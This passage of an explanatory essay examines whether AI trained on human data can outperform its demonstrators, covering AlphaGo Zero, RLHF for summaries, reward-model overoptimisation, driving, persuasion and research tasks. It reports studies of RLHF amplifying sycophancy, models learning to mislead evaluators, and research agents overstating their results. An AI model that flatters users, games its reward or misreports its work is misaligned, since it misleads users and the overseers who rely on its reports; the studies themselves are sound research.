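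In the experiment, experts knew 1% or 10% of all the facts, and α ranged from 0.8 to 1. Accuracy rose with α and became almost perfect with enough experts. But the procedure appears to have drawn each expert's errors separately, as in the denoising experiment, so wrong answers could still differ from one expert to another. This may explain part of the high accuracy. A stricter test would give all the outsiders the same false beliefs.

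Cunningham notes that a model trained on real text will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023 for characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as if they were facts. He expects similarly poor answers on conspiracy theories and other subjects where the most talkative people are the least accurate.

### Combining what different people know

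Several people can together have the facts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Cunningham gives an algebraic example, which can be adapted to house prices. One estate agent knows that houses with a garden and a garage sell for $400,000, and those with only a garage for $340,000. Another also knows the price with both, and knows that houses with only a garden sell for $370,000. Neither agent has sold a house that lacks both features. A model that learns from both agents can work out that a garden adds $60,000 and a garage $30,000, so a house without them should sell for $310,000.

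The model's answer is right only if the two effects can be added together. If a garage is worth more to buyers who have no garden, the estimate will be wrong, and neither agent's writing would show this. Both agents' prices also need to be accurate, because the model has only one source for what a garden adds and one for what a garage adds.

Cunningham suggested that a language model could translate between two languages even if nobody speaks both, but he knew of no confirmed case. He had also not found a clear question that a language model could answer and no human could.

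*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* uses a controlled experiment to test whether a model can combine facts known to different experts. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's subject. They then tested it only on two-step facts that crossed between subjects. For example, one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows who heads the government there. The researchers asked the model for the head of government of the place where Glimmerhold died.

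| Method | Correct on two-step facts that no expert knew |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common name of the right kind | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Training with single facts reworded in several ways | 37% |
| Naming the intermediate step before answering | Over 60% |

The model had learned almost all the single facts, so the difficulty was in combining them. Naming the intermediate step helped because, once the model had written "Galadron Abyss", a single expert could answer the remaining question. The researchers point out that this turns the task into skill selection.

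They also offer an account of when a model should learn to combine facts. A model that memorises two-step facts has to store each one separately, while a model that combines facts stores only the single facts and a general method of linking them. If training favours the simplest solution that fits the data, the model will combine facts once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to make up for the storage the method needs. In the experiment there were 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, but the model failed on two-thirds of the new questions. Either the linking method needs a lot of storage in a real network, or training does not reliably find the simplest solution.

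The experts in this test never wrote anything false. Errors would make it harder to combine facts, because every step has to be right. If a model is right about 80% of single facts and its errors are independent, it will get both parts of a two-step fact right only 64% of the time.

### Discovering new skills

Denoising, selection and generalisation all start from something that at least one demonstrator already knows or sometimes gets right. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* acknowledges that it leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model would acquire an ability that none of its demonstrators had. Cunningham comes closer to this with a hypothetical case in which a model finds a pattern in astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed.

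There is no sharp boundary between combining what people know and discovering something new. One biologist may know that a drug blocks a certain protein, while another knows that the protein drives a disease. A model that learned from both could propose the drug as a treatment, and the proposal might be new. It might also be wrong, for example because the drug never reaches the affected tissue. Someone would have to test the drug on patients to find out whether it works, however widely believed the two facts are and however expert the biologists.

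## Training on judgments and checked results instead of demonstrations

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for outputs that no human has demonstrated, just as a drug trial can show that a treatment works even if no doctor has ever prescribed it. The score doesn't depend on how closely the model imitates humans, so the argument that perfect imitation stops at human performance no longer applies.

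A score helps only if the system sometimes produces something better than its demonstrators would, and a person or program can recognise it as better. Recognising is often easier than producing. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 89 × 97 with one multiplication. Most people can't write a good joke on demand, but they can tell which of two jokes is funnier. Cunningham attributes this gap to tacit knowledge, which people use when judging something but can't consciously draw on when trying to produce it. He compares it to memory, since people are much better at recognising a word they saw earlier than at recalling it. A model that learns how people judge can search for the outputs they would rate most highly, including some that none of them could have written.

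Whoever chooses the score also decides what counts as a mistake. If a system that advises the chess beginner earns a point for each game she wins, it will learn to keep her knights out of forks, because forks lose games. It doesn't have to infer from her moves that she wants to win, because its designers already assumed she does.

### Go with and without human games

The board game Go offers the cleanest comparison between the two kinds of training, because its rules settle who won. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move, along with an estimate v of who will win. Training repeats three steps:

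1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using the network to choose which moves to explore. The search yields new move probabilities, π, which are usually much better than p.
2. The program plays both sides of a game in this way, and the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. The network's weights change so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.

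Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss for each position is

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

The second term is the cross-entropy loss from imitation learning. The network still imitates a demonstrator, which is a search that uses the network itself to look ahead, much as each model in iterated amplification imitates a person assisted by the previous model. When the network improves, so does the search. The first term keeps the process directed at winning, because the search relies on v, and v is trained to match the results of real games.

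Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games from an online Go server, and had it play using a similar search. The table compares the two networks on games between professionals.

| | Trained on human moves | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Mean squared error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

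The self-play network predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the human-trained network, but it predicted the winners of games more accurately. It also beat the human-trained network within the first 24 hours of training, so ranking the two by how well they predicted human moves would have put the weaker player first.

The self-play network still matched about half of professionals' moves, although it had never seen a human game. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. Beginners learn early about "ladders", long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

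A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, which had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It also beat AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games, by 89 games to 11. This suggests that human games gave no lasting advantage, but Master also used hand-designed features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search, since the network's rating without it was only 3,055.

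Go suits this method unusually well because a program can simulate any sequence of moves perfectly, and a move is a mistake if it lowers the chance of winning. Even that definition assumes the player wants to win, which isn't true of a parent trying to lose to a child.

### Learning from human judgments

No rule determines which of two summaries is better, so developers have to ask people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on summaries that posters had written of their own posts. Hired labellers then compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers fitted a reward model to about 65,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to score highly on the reward model.

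The labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback reached about 70%, or about 65% after the researchers adjusted for its tendency to write longer summaries.

These models are now very old, but they gave early evidence that training on judgments can make a model outperform the people who supplied its demonstrations. Cunningham doubts that the comparison was quite fair, because the labellers had explicit criteria for a good summary that the Reddit users had no particular reason to meet. The Reddit users may have been trying to do something else, such as attract readers.

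Researchers still have to infer a goal when they fit the reward model. The standard formula assumes that a labeller is Boltzmann-rational, so any consistent pattern in the labeller's choices becomes part of the inferred goal. If labellers skim and favour whichever summary looks more thorough, the reward model will give higher scores to summaries that look thorough. The reward model can also add errors that the labellers didn't make. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model had a stronger bias towards length than people had. They had people make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

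### How optimisation exposes errors in the reward

A reward model that is right about most outputs can still be a poor target for optimization. Suppose 1% of the summaries a system generates are bad but get very high scores. If the system generates two summaries and keeps the one with the higher score, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of the two is a bad summary of this kind. If it generates 500, the chance is about 99%, and it will probably keep a bad one. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring outputs more common whether or not they deserve their scores.

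Stiennon and colleagues measured this by optimising summarisers more and more strongly against an early reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse in the labellers' opinion, although the reward model predicted improvement, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examined the same problem using a large reward model in place of human judges. Quality, as scored by that model, at first rose with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, then fell.

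More comparisons postpone the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that a given response is relevant to the current request. The limit depends on the distance the model has moved or the information in the comparisons, whichever is smaller. With p = 1 and no restriction on K, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow at most 5.4, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by less than 40%.

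To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then used the small models to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. When the comparisons contained no random errors, the square root of log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. The exact shape is therefore uncertain, but both formulas imply sharply diminishing returns.

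This experiment treated the large model's judgments as correct by definition. Real raters can be wrong, and more comparisons then train the reward model to reproduce their mistakes more accurately. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses one such mistake in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a preference for responses that agree with the user. The paper uses the earlier formula for training from an existing policy, but writes its factor as e^(βr), so a larger β means stronger optimisation. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones.

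A mild bias can grow into a strong one this way. Suppose raters prefer a response that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it 73% of the time, which the reward model represents as a one-point lead. Suppose also that the original model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time.

| Strength of optimisation, β | Chance that the model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
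| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 97% |

With strong optimisation, the model agrees more consistently than the raters preferred agreement. A perfect imitator of the raters' choices would stop at 73%.

To find out how often real reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others as the number of responses grew.

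The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at its original 20%. But the developers would need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect agreement with them, so they would be correcting the raters using their own model of the raters' errors.

More worryingly, training on feedback may make models better at fooling the people who evaluate them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that evaluators' error rate on programming answers rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after such training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the evidence in an ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code for the paper's other task, answering questions about stories, cut off most of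 each story. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible.

When they supplied the full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the apparent deception disappeared. They did not repeat the programming experiment or the tests with human evaluators, so their results do not directly refute the rise to 45.7%. But the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, so that figure is weak evidence about ordinary training. The programming experiment also rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, rather than using a model of human judgment, so any misleading behaviour there came from optimising an incomplete automatic check.

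### Automatic checks and repeated sampling

An automatic check avoids the raters' biases, but it is only as good as the standard it applies. Before researchers used reward models for summaries, they often used ROUGE, a score based on how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising ROUGE stopped improving summaries sooner, and at a much lower quality, than optimising their reward model. ROUGE also measures closeness to a demonstration, so even a better summary loses points for differing from the human one.

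A proof checker or a thorough set of software tests doesn't have this problem, because it accepts any answer that works. Even without further training, such a check makes it worthwhile to sample many answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 500. A perfect checker can identify any correct answer among them. Without a checker, a user can only pick an answer at random, with a 1% chance of being right, or take the most common answer, which may be a mistake repeated across many attempts.

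Checkers that make occasional errors are much less useful on hard problems. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 1% of incorrect ones. The table shows the probability that a passing program is correct.

| Model's success rate per attempt | Tests pass 1% of incorrect programs | Tests pass 0.1% of incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

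More attempts do not change these percentages, because the proportions of right and wrong programs stay the same. Right answers are rarer on harder problems, so the tests have to be stricter for a program that passes to be as likely to be right.

Training on verifiable rewards builds the benefit of repeated sampling into the model by making the steps in its successful attempts more probable. If the checker gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, the best policy multiplies the original probability of every right answer by the same factor. Correct solutions therefore keep their probabilities relative to each other, and a solution that the model never produces stays at zero probability.

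This description treats each problem separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. A model that learns to check its arithmetic on easy problems may start doing so on harder ones it had never solved, which can give it some successes there to learn from. AlphaGo Zero progressed similarly from random moves to new corner sequences, so we can't tell from the formula alone how far training can take a model from its starting point.

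### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts or more, the base models could generally solve the same problems and often more. On this evidence, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. Karan and Du's power sampling, which came close to reinforcement learning on several benchmarks without further training, supports the same conclusion.

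Success over many attempts can overstate what a base model can do. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including it. Proofs and programs make better tests, because a lucky guess is much less likely to pass.

Liu and colleagues reported the opposite result in another 2025 paper, on a method called ProRL. After unusually long reinforcement learning, their models solved some problems that the base models failed to solve however many times they tried. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was unconvinced when he wrote about the dispute in mid-2026. He noted that the paper's graphs stop at 256 attempts per problem and that the total number of attempts is unclear. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

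Byrnes also pointed out that a long problem can make a modest improvement look like a new ability. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1²⁰, or one in 10²⁰, so at a million attempts per second it would need about three million years on average. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the chance rises to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Byrnes would not call this a new kind of solution, because the base model could already produce every step, but in practice the trained model can solve a problem that the base model could not.

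The two sides therefore partly disagree about what to count as an ability. The base model's one chance in 10²⁰ is too small to show up in any practical number of attempts, so if we compared models by repeated sampling, reinforcement learning would get credit for the whole solution. If we looked at individual steps, most of the credit would go to pre-training. An interpretability study co-written by Neel Nanda examined what changes inside models and found that reinforcement learning mainly taught them when to use reasoning strategies they already had, such as going back to an earlier step. That fits the view that pre-training deserves most of the credit, but Byrnes cautions that the study used older models and may not describe the latest ones.

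Byrnes concluded that language models get most of their capabilities from imitation, even though reinforcement learning makes a great practical difference. He illustrated this by measuring how far each stage narrows down the possible outputs, counting each doubling of the chance of success as one bit. If imitation raises the chance of success from one in 10¹⁰⁰ to one in 1,000, it contributes about 322 bits. Reinforcement learning that then raises the chance to 90% contributes about 10. By the same method, reinforcement learning contributes 65 bits on the 20-step problem. Byrnes argues that imitation's contribution also grows in such cases, because a random sequence of tokens would be even less likely to contain a long solution than a short one.

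Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, makes a related argument about how much a model can learn from each unit of computing in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). During most of pre-training, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. A task that ends only in success or failure gives at most one bit, however long the attempt was. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and at most 0.000001 for an attempt of a million. The model can get the full bit only when it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average result gives 0.08 bits, because failure is almost certain.

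Ord warns against reading too much into these figures. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, developers can give partial credit, and some information is far more valuable than other information. For example, whether a proof works matters more to a mathematician than the exact wording of a hasty website comment. Companies also spend a substantial share of their training budgets on reinforcement learning, which they would have little reason to do if its bits were no more valuable than those from ordinary text.

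The number of bits a system receives may be a poor measure of how much it can learn. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, and their results contain at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes, yet it surpassed every human player. The rules of Go determine which moves are best, and the program used search to work out some of the consequences of those rules at every move. Mathematical axioms likewise determine which theorems follow, so a system with a proof checker could learn a great deal by computation with little information from outside.

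Ord attributes the success of reinforcement learning to the deep ability it produces in narrow areas. DeepMind's Go programs were superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses, whereas pre-training gave language models some competence in almost everything people write about. He therefore expects reinforcement learning to improve models mainly in the subjects that companies train them on, with fewer unexpected gains elsewhere.

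As further evidence, Byrnes noted that models still reason in fairly readable language. A reward for correct answers doesn't favour readable reasoning, so he would expect a model thoroughly transformed by reinforcement learning to drift into reasoning that people could not follow. One reply is that mathematicians also write original ideas in ordinary words, even when the thinking behind them was hard to put into words. Readable reasoning is decent evidence that the model still relies on human language, but weaker evidence about where its ideas come from.

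### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Several months after Byrnes wrote, AI systems solved a series of well-known open problems. In October 2026 an internal Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions, one about how fast computers can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other about how fast they can find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026).

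In November OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts described that month as the two big open problems in optimisation. One disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the number of edges on the shortest path between two corners of a high-dimensional shape, and the proof checker Lean accepted the disproof. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in December that an internal model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

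No one had demonstrated a solution to any of these problems, so the models did better on them than any of their demonstrators had. It is unclear from the results which stage of training made this possible. The companies have published the proofs and described how people and programs checked them, but as of early December they had not fully described how they trained the models. It is not publicly known how much reinforcement learning the models received, whether proof checkers supplied the rewards, or how many failed attempts came before each success. Outside researchers also cannot repeat Yue and colleagues' comparison, because they have no access to the base models.

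The results fit well with Byrnes's prediction that language models would be strongest where they have both human ideas to learn from and automatic checks to train on, since mathematics has plenty of both. He had also contrasted earlier AI proofs, which mathematicians could quickly understand using concepts they already had, with the self-taught game programs, which built up knowledge without people's help. A five-page argument, and a proof that two specialists could soon improve, look more like new combinations of existing ideas than a separate kind of mathematics.

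But a proof can be easy to follow and still very hard to find. Specialists had known most of the relevant concepts for years without solving these problems. If Byrnes is right that the models' abilities come mostly from imitation, then imitation with a comparatively small addition can be enough for major discoveries. The 20-step example shows how this could happen. A model that is moderately more reliable at each familiar step can complete arguments it would otherwise almost never finish. Reinforcement learning could equally have given the models new ways of reasoning, and we can't tell from the published proofs which explanation is right.

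A proof checker also leaves people to judge whether the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every transformation of the relevant kind maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. If the formal statement left out "nontrivial", the subspace containing only zero would always qualify. The checker would accept a one-line proof that the answer is yes, although the answer to the real question is no.

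## Where the limit binds most

The limit on imitation matters a great deal for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Christiano thought that goal inference with a simple error model could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because the consequences of those tasks spread well beyond any simple domain.

Several differences lie behind this contrast. The most basic is how far people are from the best possible performance, since a perfect imitator gives up that whole distance. How much of it a system can recover depends on the work:

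- If a simple error model fits, the system can infer people's goals and pursue them more skilfully.
- Favouring the most common answer helps if people make different mistakes and hurts if they share them.
- If someone can check results soon and cheaply, reinforcement learning can reward whatever works.
- If progress needs concepts that nobody has written down, the system has to invent them.

The table gives rough judgments for four kinds of work.

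| | Driving | Persuasion | Research | Public policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room for improvement on people | Moderate | Unknown | Large | Probably large |
| Simple error model | Fits well | Fits partly | Fits poorly | Fits poorly |
| Shared mistakes | Few | Some | Many within a field | Many |
| Time needed to check a result | Seconds, in simulation | Minutes, by survey | Days to years | Decades, if ever |
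| New concepts | Rarely needed | Rarely needed | Often needed | Sometimes needed |

People fall far short of perfect play in Go and perfect reasoning in mathematics, but systems can outperform their human demonstrators in both because results can be checked exactly. A large gap between human and perfect performance is therefore not enough to make the limit bind.

### Driving

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), working at Waymo, found in *ChauffeurNet* that behaviour cloning, or plain imitation of human drivers, could not handle complex situations even after training on 30 million examples. They altered recordings of human driving to create collisions and departures from the road, then added penalties for such events to the training loss.

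Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their system maximises

expected total reward + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

The second term is the average log-probability that the system gives to the recorded drivers' actions, and λ sets its weight. The reward covers only safety. It is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and it becomes negative as the car gets closer. This error model treats getting too close as a mistake and everything else the drivers do as worth copying.

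The researchers trained four systems on the hardest 10% of their ten-second recordings, then tested the systems in simulation. A system failed if it collided with something or left the road.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of tests | Failures, all tests | Distance covered, as a share of the human driver's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
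| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest tests, the combined system failed 38% less often than the best pure imitator. The two did about equally well over all the tests, so the reward helped most in dangerous situations, where demonstrations are scarce. The system trained on reward alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered much less of the route. It was not rewarded for making progress and had no human driving to copy.

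None of these systems drove better than people. A failure rate of 2.81% per ten-second test is about one failure every six minutes. The simulator caused some of the failures, because the other vehicles replayed recorded movements and could not react. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined system, 15 were collisions in which another vehicle hit the car after the car departed from the recorded drive. The experiment shows that a reward can reduce an imitator's shortfall, but it does not test whether the reward can make a system better than its demonstrators.

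Waymo's current cars also learn from more than imitation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in a simulator, with an automatic "Critic" that evaluates the driving. When the Critic flags poor driving on real roads, the company generates a better alternative and trains on it. Its driverless mileage now far exceeds its data from human drivers. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), simulated traffic now reacts to the car, and the Critic checks for problems with safety, legality, smoothness and comfort. Waymo's engineers therefore decide much of what counts as a mistake.

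Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common. The comparison excludes freeways, and the human figure for injury crashes is adjusted for unreported crashes.

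An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the general finding. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

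Both analyses compare the cars with average drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones, so they address Cunningham's weak standard. A system that copied only sober, alert drivers might also meet it. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, which human drivers lack, and a separate program that checks each planned movement. The crash figures therefore measure the combined effect, not how much of the improvement came from going beyond imitation.

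### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against several groups of human persuaders. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift in points, relative to people who had chatted about something unrelated.

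| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | Further shift produced by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. Forty-three of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the main analysis of the first two studies, none of the 275 human persuaders matched the AI's average, so the AI also met Cunningham's strong standard, which requires beating the best individual.

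Most of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. That fits the argument about perfect imitation, since imitating humans perfectly does not limit speed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) likewise attributes most superhuman performance by imitators to performing human actions faster and more consistently. A system that argued as well as an elite debater but wrote five times as much could produce the results in the table.

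The study does not show that imitation alone would be enough. The persuaders were general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which the researchers prompted to supply a lot of information. Such models have normally been trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Giving the same instructions to a base model would be a better test of imitation, though a base model might follow them badly.

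In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the policy experiments, the shift produced by the AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

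The score in the policy experiments also counts every shift in opinion as a success. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner got wrong. A debater who leaves out a doubtful statistic for the sake of honesty is therefore likely to score lower.

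### Research judgment

Researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking, which results to trust and when to abandon an idea. Current AI systems do much worse at this than at programming. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

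Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar weakness in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method.

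In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make it harder for them to improve by judging their own work.

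These systems performed worse than skilled people, so a ceiling at human level cannot be what limited them. One possible cause is that papers contain finished arguments but few of the abandoned ideas behind them, so a model has little research judgment to imitate. The models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so this is a weakness of current systems in general, and imitation may be only part of the cause.

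The cost of checking probably matters too. Each test of a new training method requires running it, which costs money, whereas a proof checker can reject thousands of bad proofs cheaply. That may help explain why AI systems solved famous mathematical problems in the same months. But unreleased models produced several of those proofs, and those models may be more capable than the ones Epoch AI tested.

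### Policy, ethics and long-range strategy

The record of city councils' transport decisions includes their mistakes, and planners often make the same ones. In the mid-twentieth century many cities demolished neighbourhoods to build motorways, and many planners now regret it. A system that favoured the most common plans of that period would have recommended more motorways.

Waiting for results may not settle the question either, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other plan. Suppose the railway would raise average incomes by 5% after 20 years, while incomes in comparable cities differ for other reasons with a standard deviation of 20%. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the railway's effect would need about 250 cities on each plan and take 20 years. A simulation would be faster, but its designers would have to assume how residents respond. Waymo can compare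 its simulated traffic with millions of miles of real driving each week, but planners have no comparable data.

A bad long-range strategy can also succeed for decades. If a military strategy has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophic war each year, there is still a 61% chance that 50 years will pass without one. The general who recommended it will look wise, and a system that learns from successful generals will copy the recommendation. How well someone runs a company is somewhat easier to judge because profits arrive every year, but a few good years can also reflect luck or hide neglected risks.

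Even perfect knowledge of the consequences would leave some questions open. Suppose everyone knew that the railway would raise average incomes but force 2,000 tenants out of their homes. Whether building it is a mistake would still depend on how much weight the tenants' losses should have. Demonstrations show how much weight earlier councils gave such losses, but that weight may be what needs correcting. A developer who writes a reward function instead has to choose the weight before training starts.

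Developers could ask people to judge the system's advice. The persuasion experiments suggest this is risky, because participants were poor at noticing false claims. A system rewarded for approval might learn to argue persuasively for policies without learning to choose better ones, and its developers couldn't tell the difference without a reliable outcome to check against.

The limit is most restrictive in policy, where there is little to correct an attempt to go beyond imitation. No test could show that an AI system sets better policy than people do unless the testers first agreed on what makes a policy better. They might agree in some cases. Almost everyone would count a famine as a failure, for example, and a system could help prevent one without resolving deeper disagreements.

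### Whether imitation can copy months of learning

Someone who works on a hard problem for years may end up thinking about it in a completely new way. In March 2026 Byrnes argued that an imitator can copy what a person knows today, but not the process by which months of learning change that person.

Byrnes imagined a network that learns the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning and improves over a million steps. A second network, of the kind used in language models, learns to predict the first network's moves throughout this training. Its developers then freeze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and let it play. Byrnes doubts that the second network would keep improving over the next 10 million moves as the first might, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the first network's weights without changing its own.

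Unlike the easy goal inference problem, this obstacle would disappear with unlimited computing power. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator could discover the player's learning algorithm and run it, and that existing networks can imitate a small number of learning steps.

In the discussion that followed, Byrnes proposed a test. Developers would remove everything related to linear algebra from a language model's training data, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can draw on while answering. He predicted that the model could not solve difficult problems that went beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A model has a fixed number of layers to work through such a chain before it produces each token. A human student would take weeks, and her brain would change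 as she learned. Nobody had run this experiment when he proposed it.

One commenter replied that after working out what a matrix is, the model could write notes that its early layers would process quickly, leaving the later layers free for harder ideas. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write notes that suit how it processes text. Byrnes answered that notes only make the textbook longer, and that the model must still make sense of the whole book afresh for every token. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning and that it might be very inefficient. But notes do carry conclusions from one step to the next, so the fixed number of layers does not rule out long chains of learning. It is unclear whether a model can write notes good enough to replace changes in its weights.

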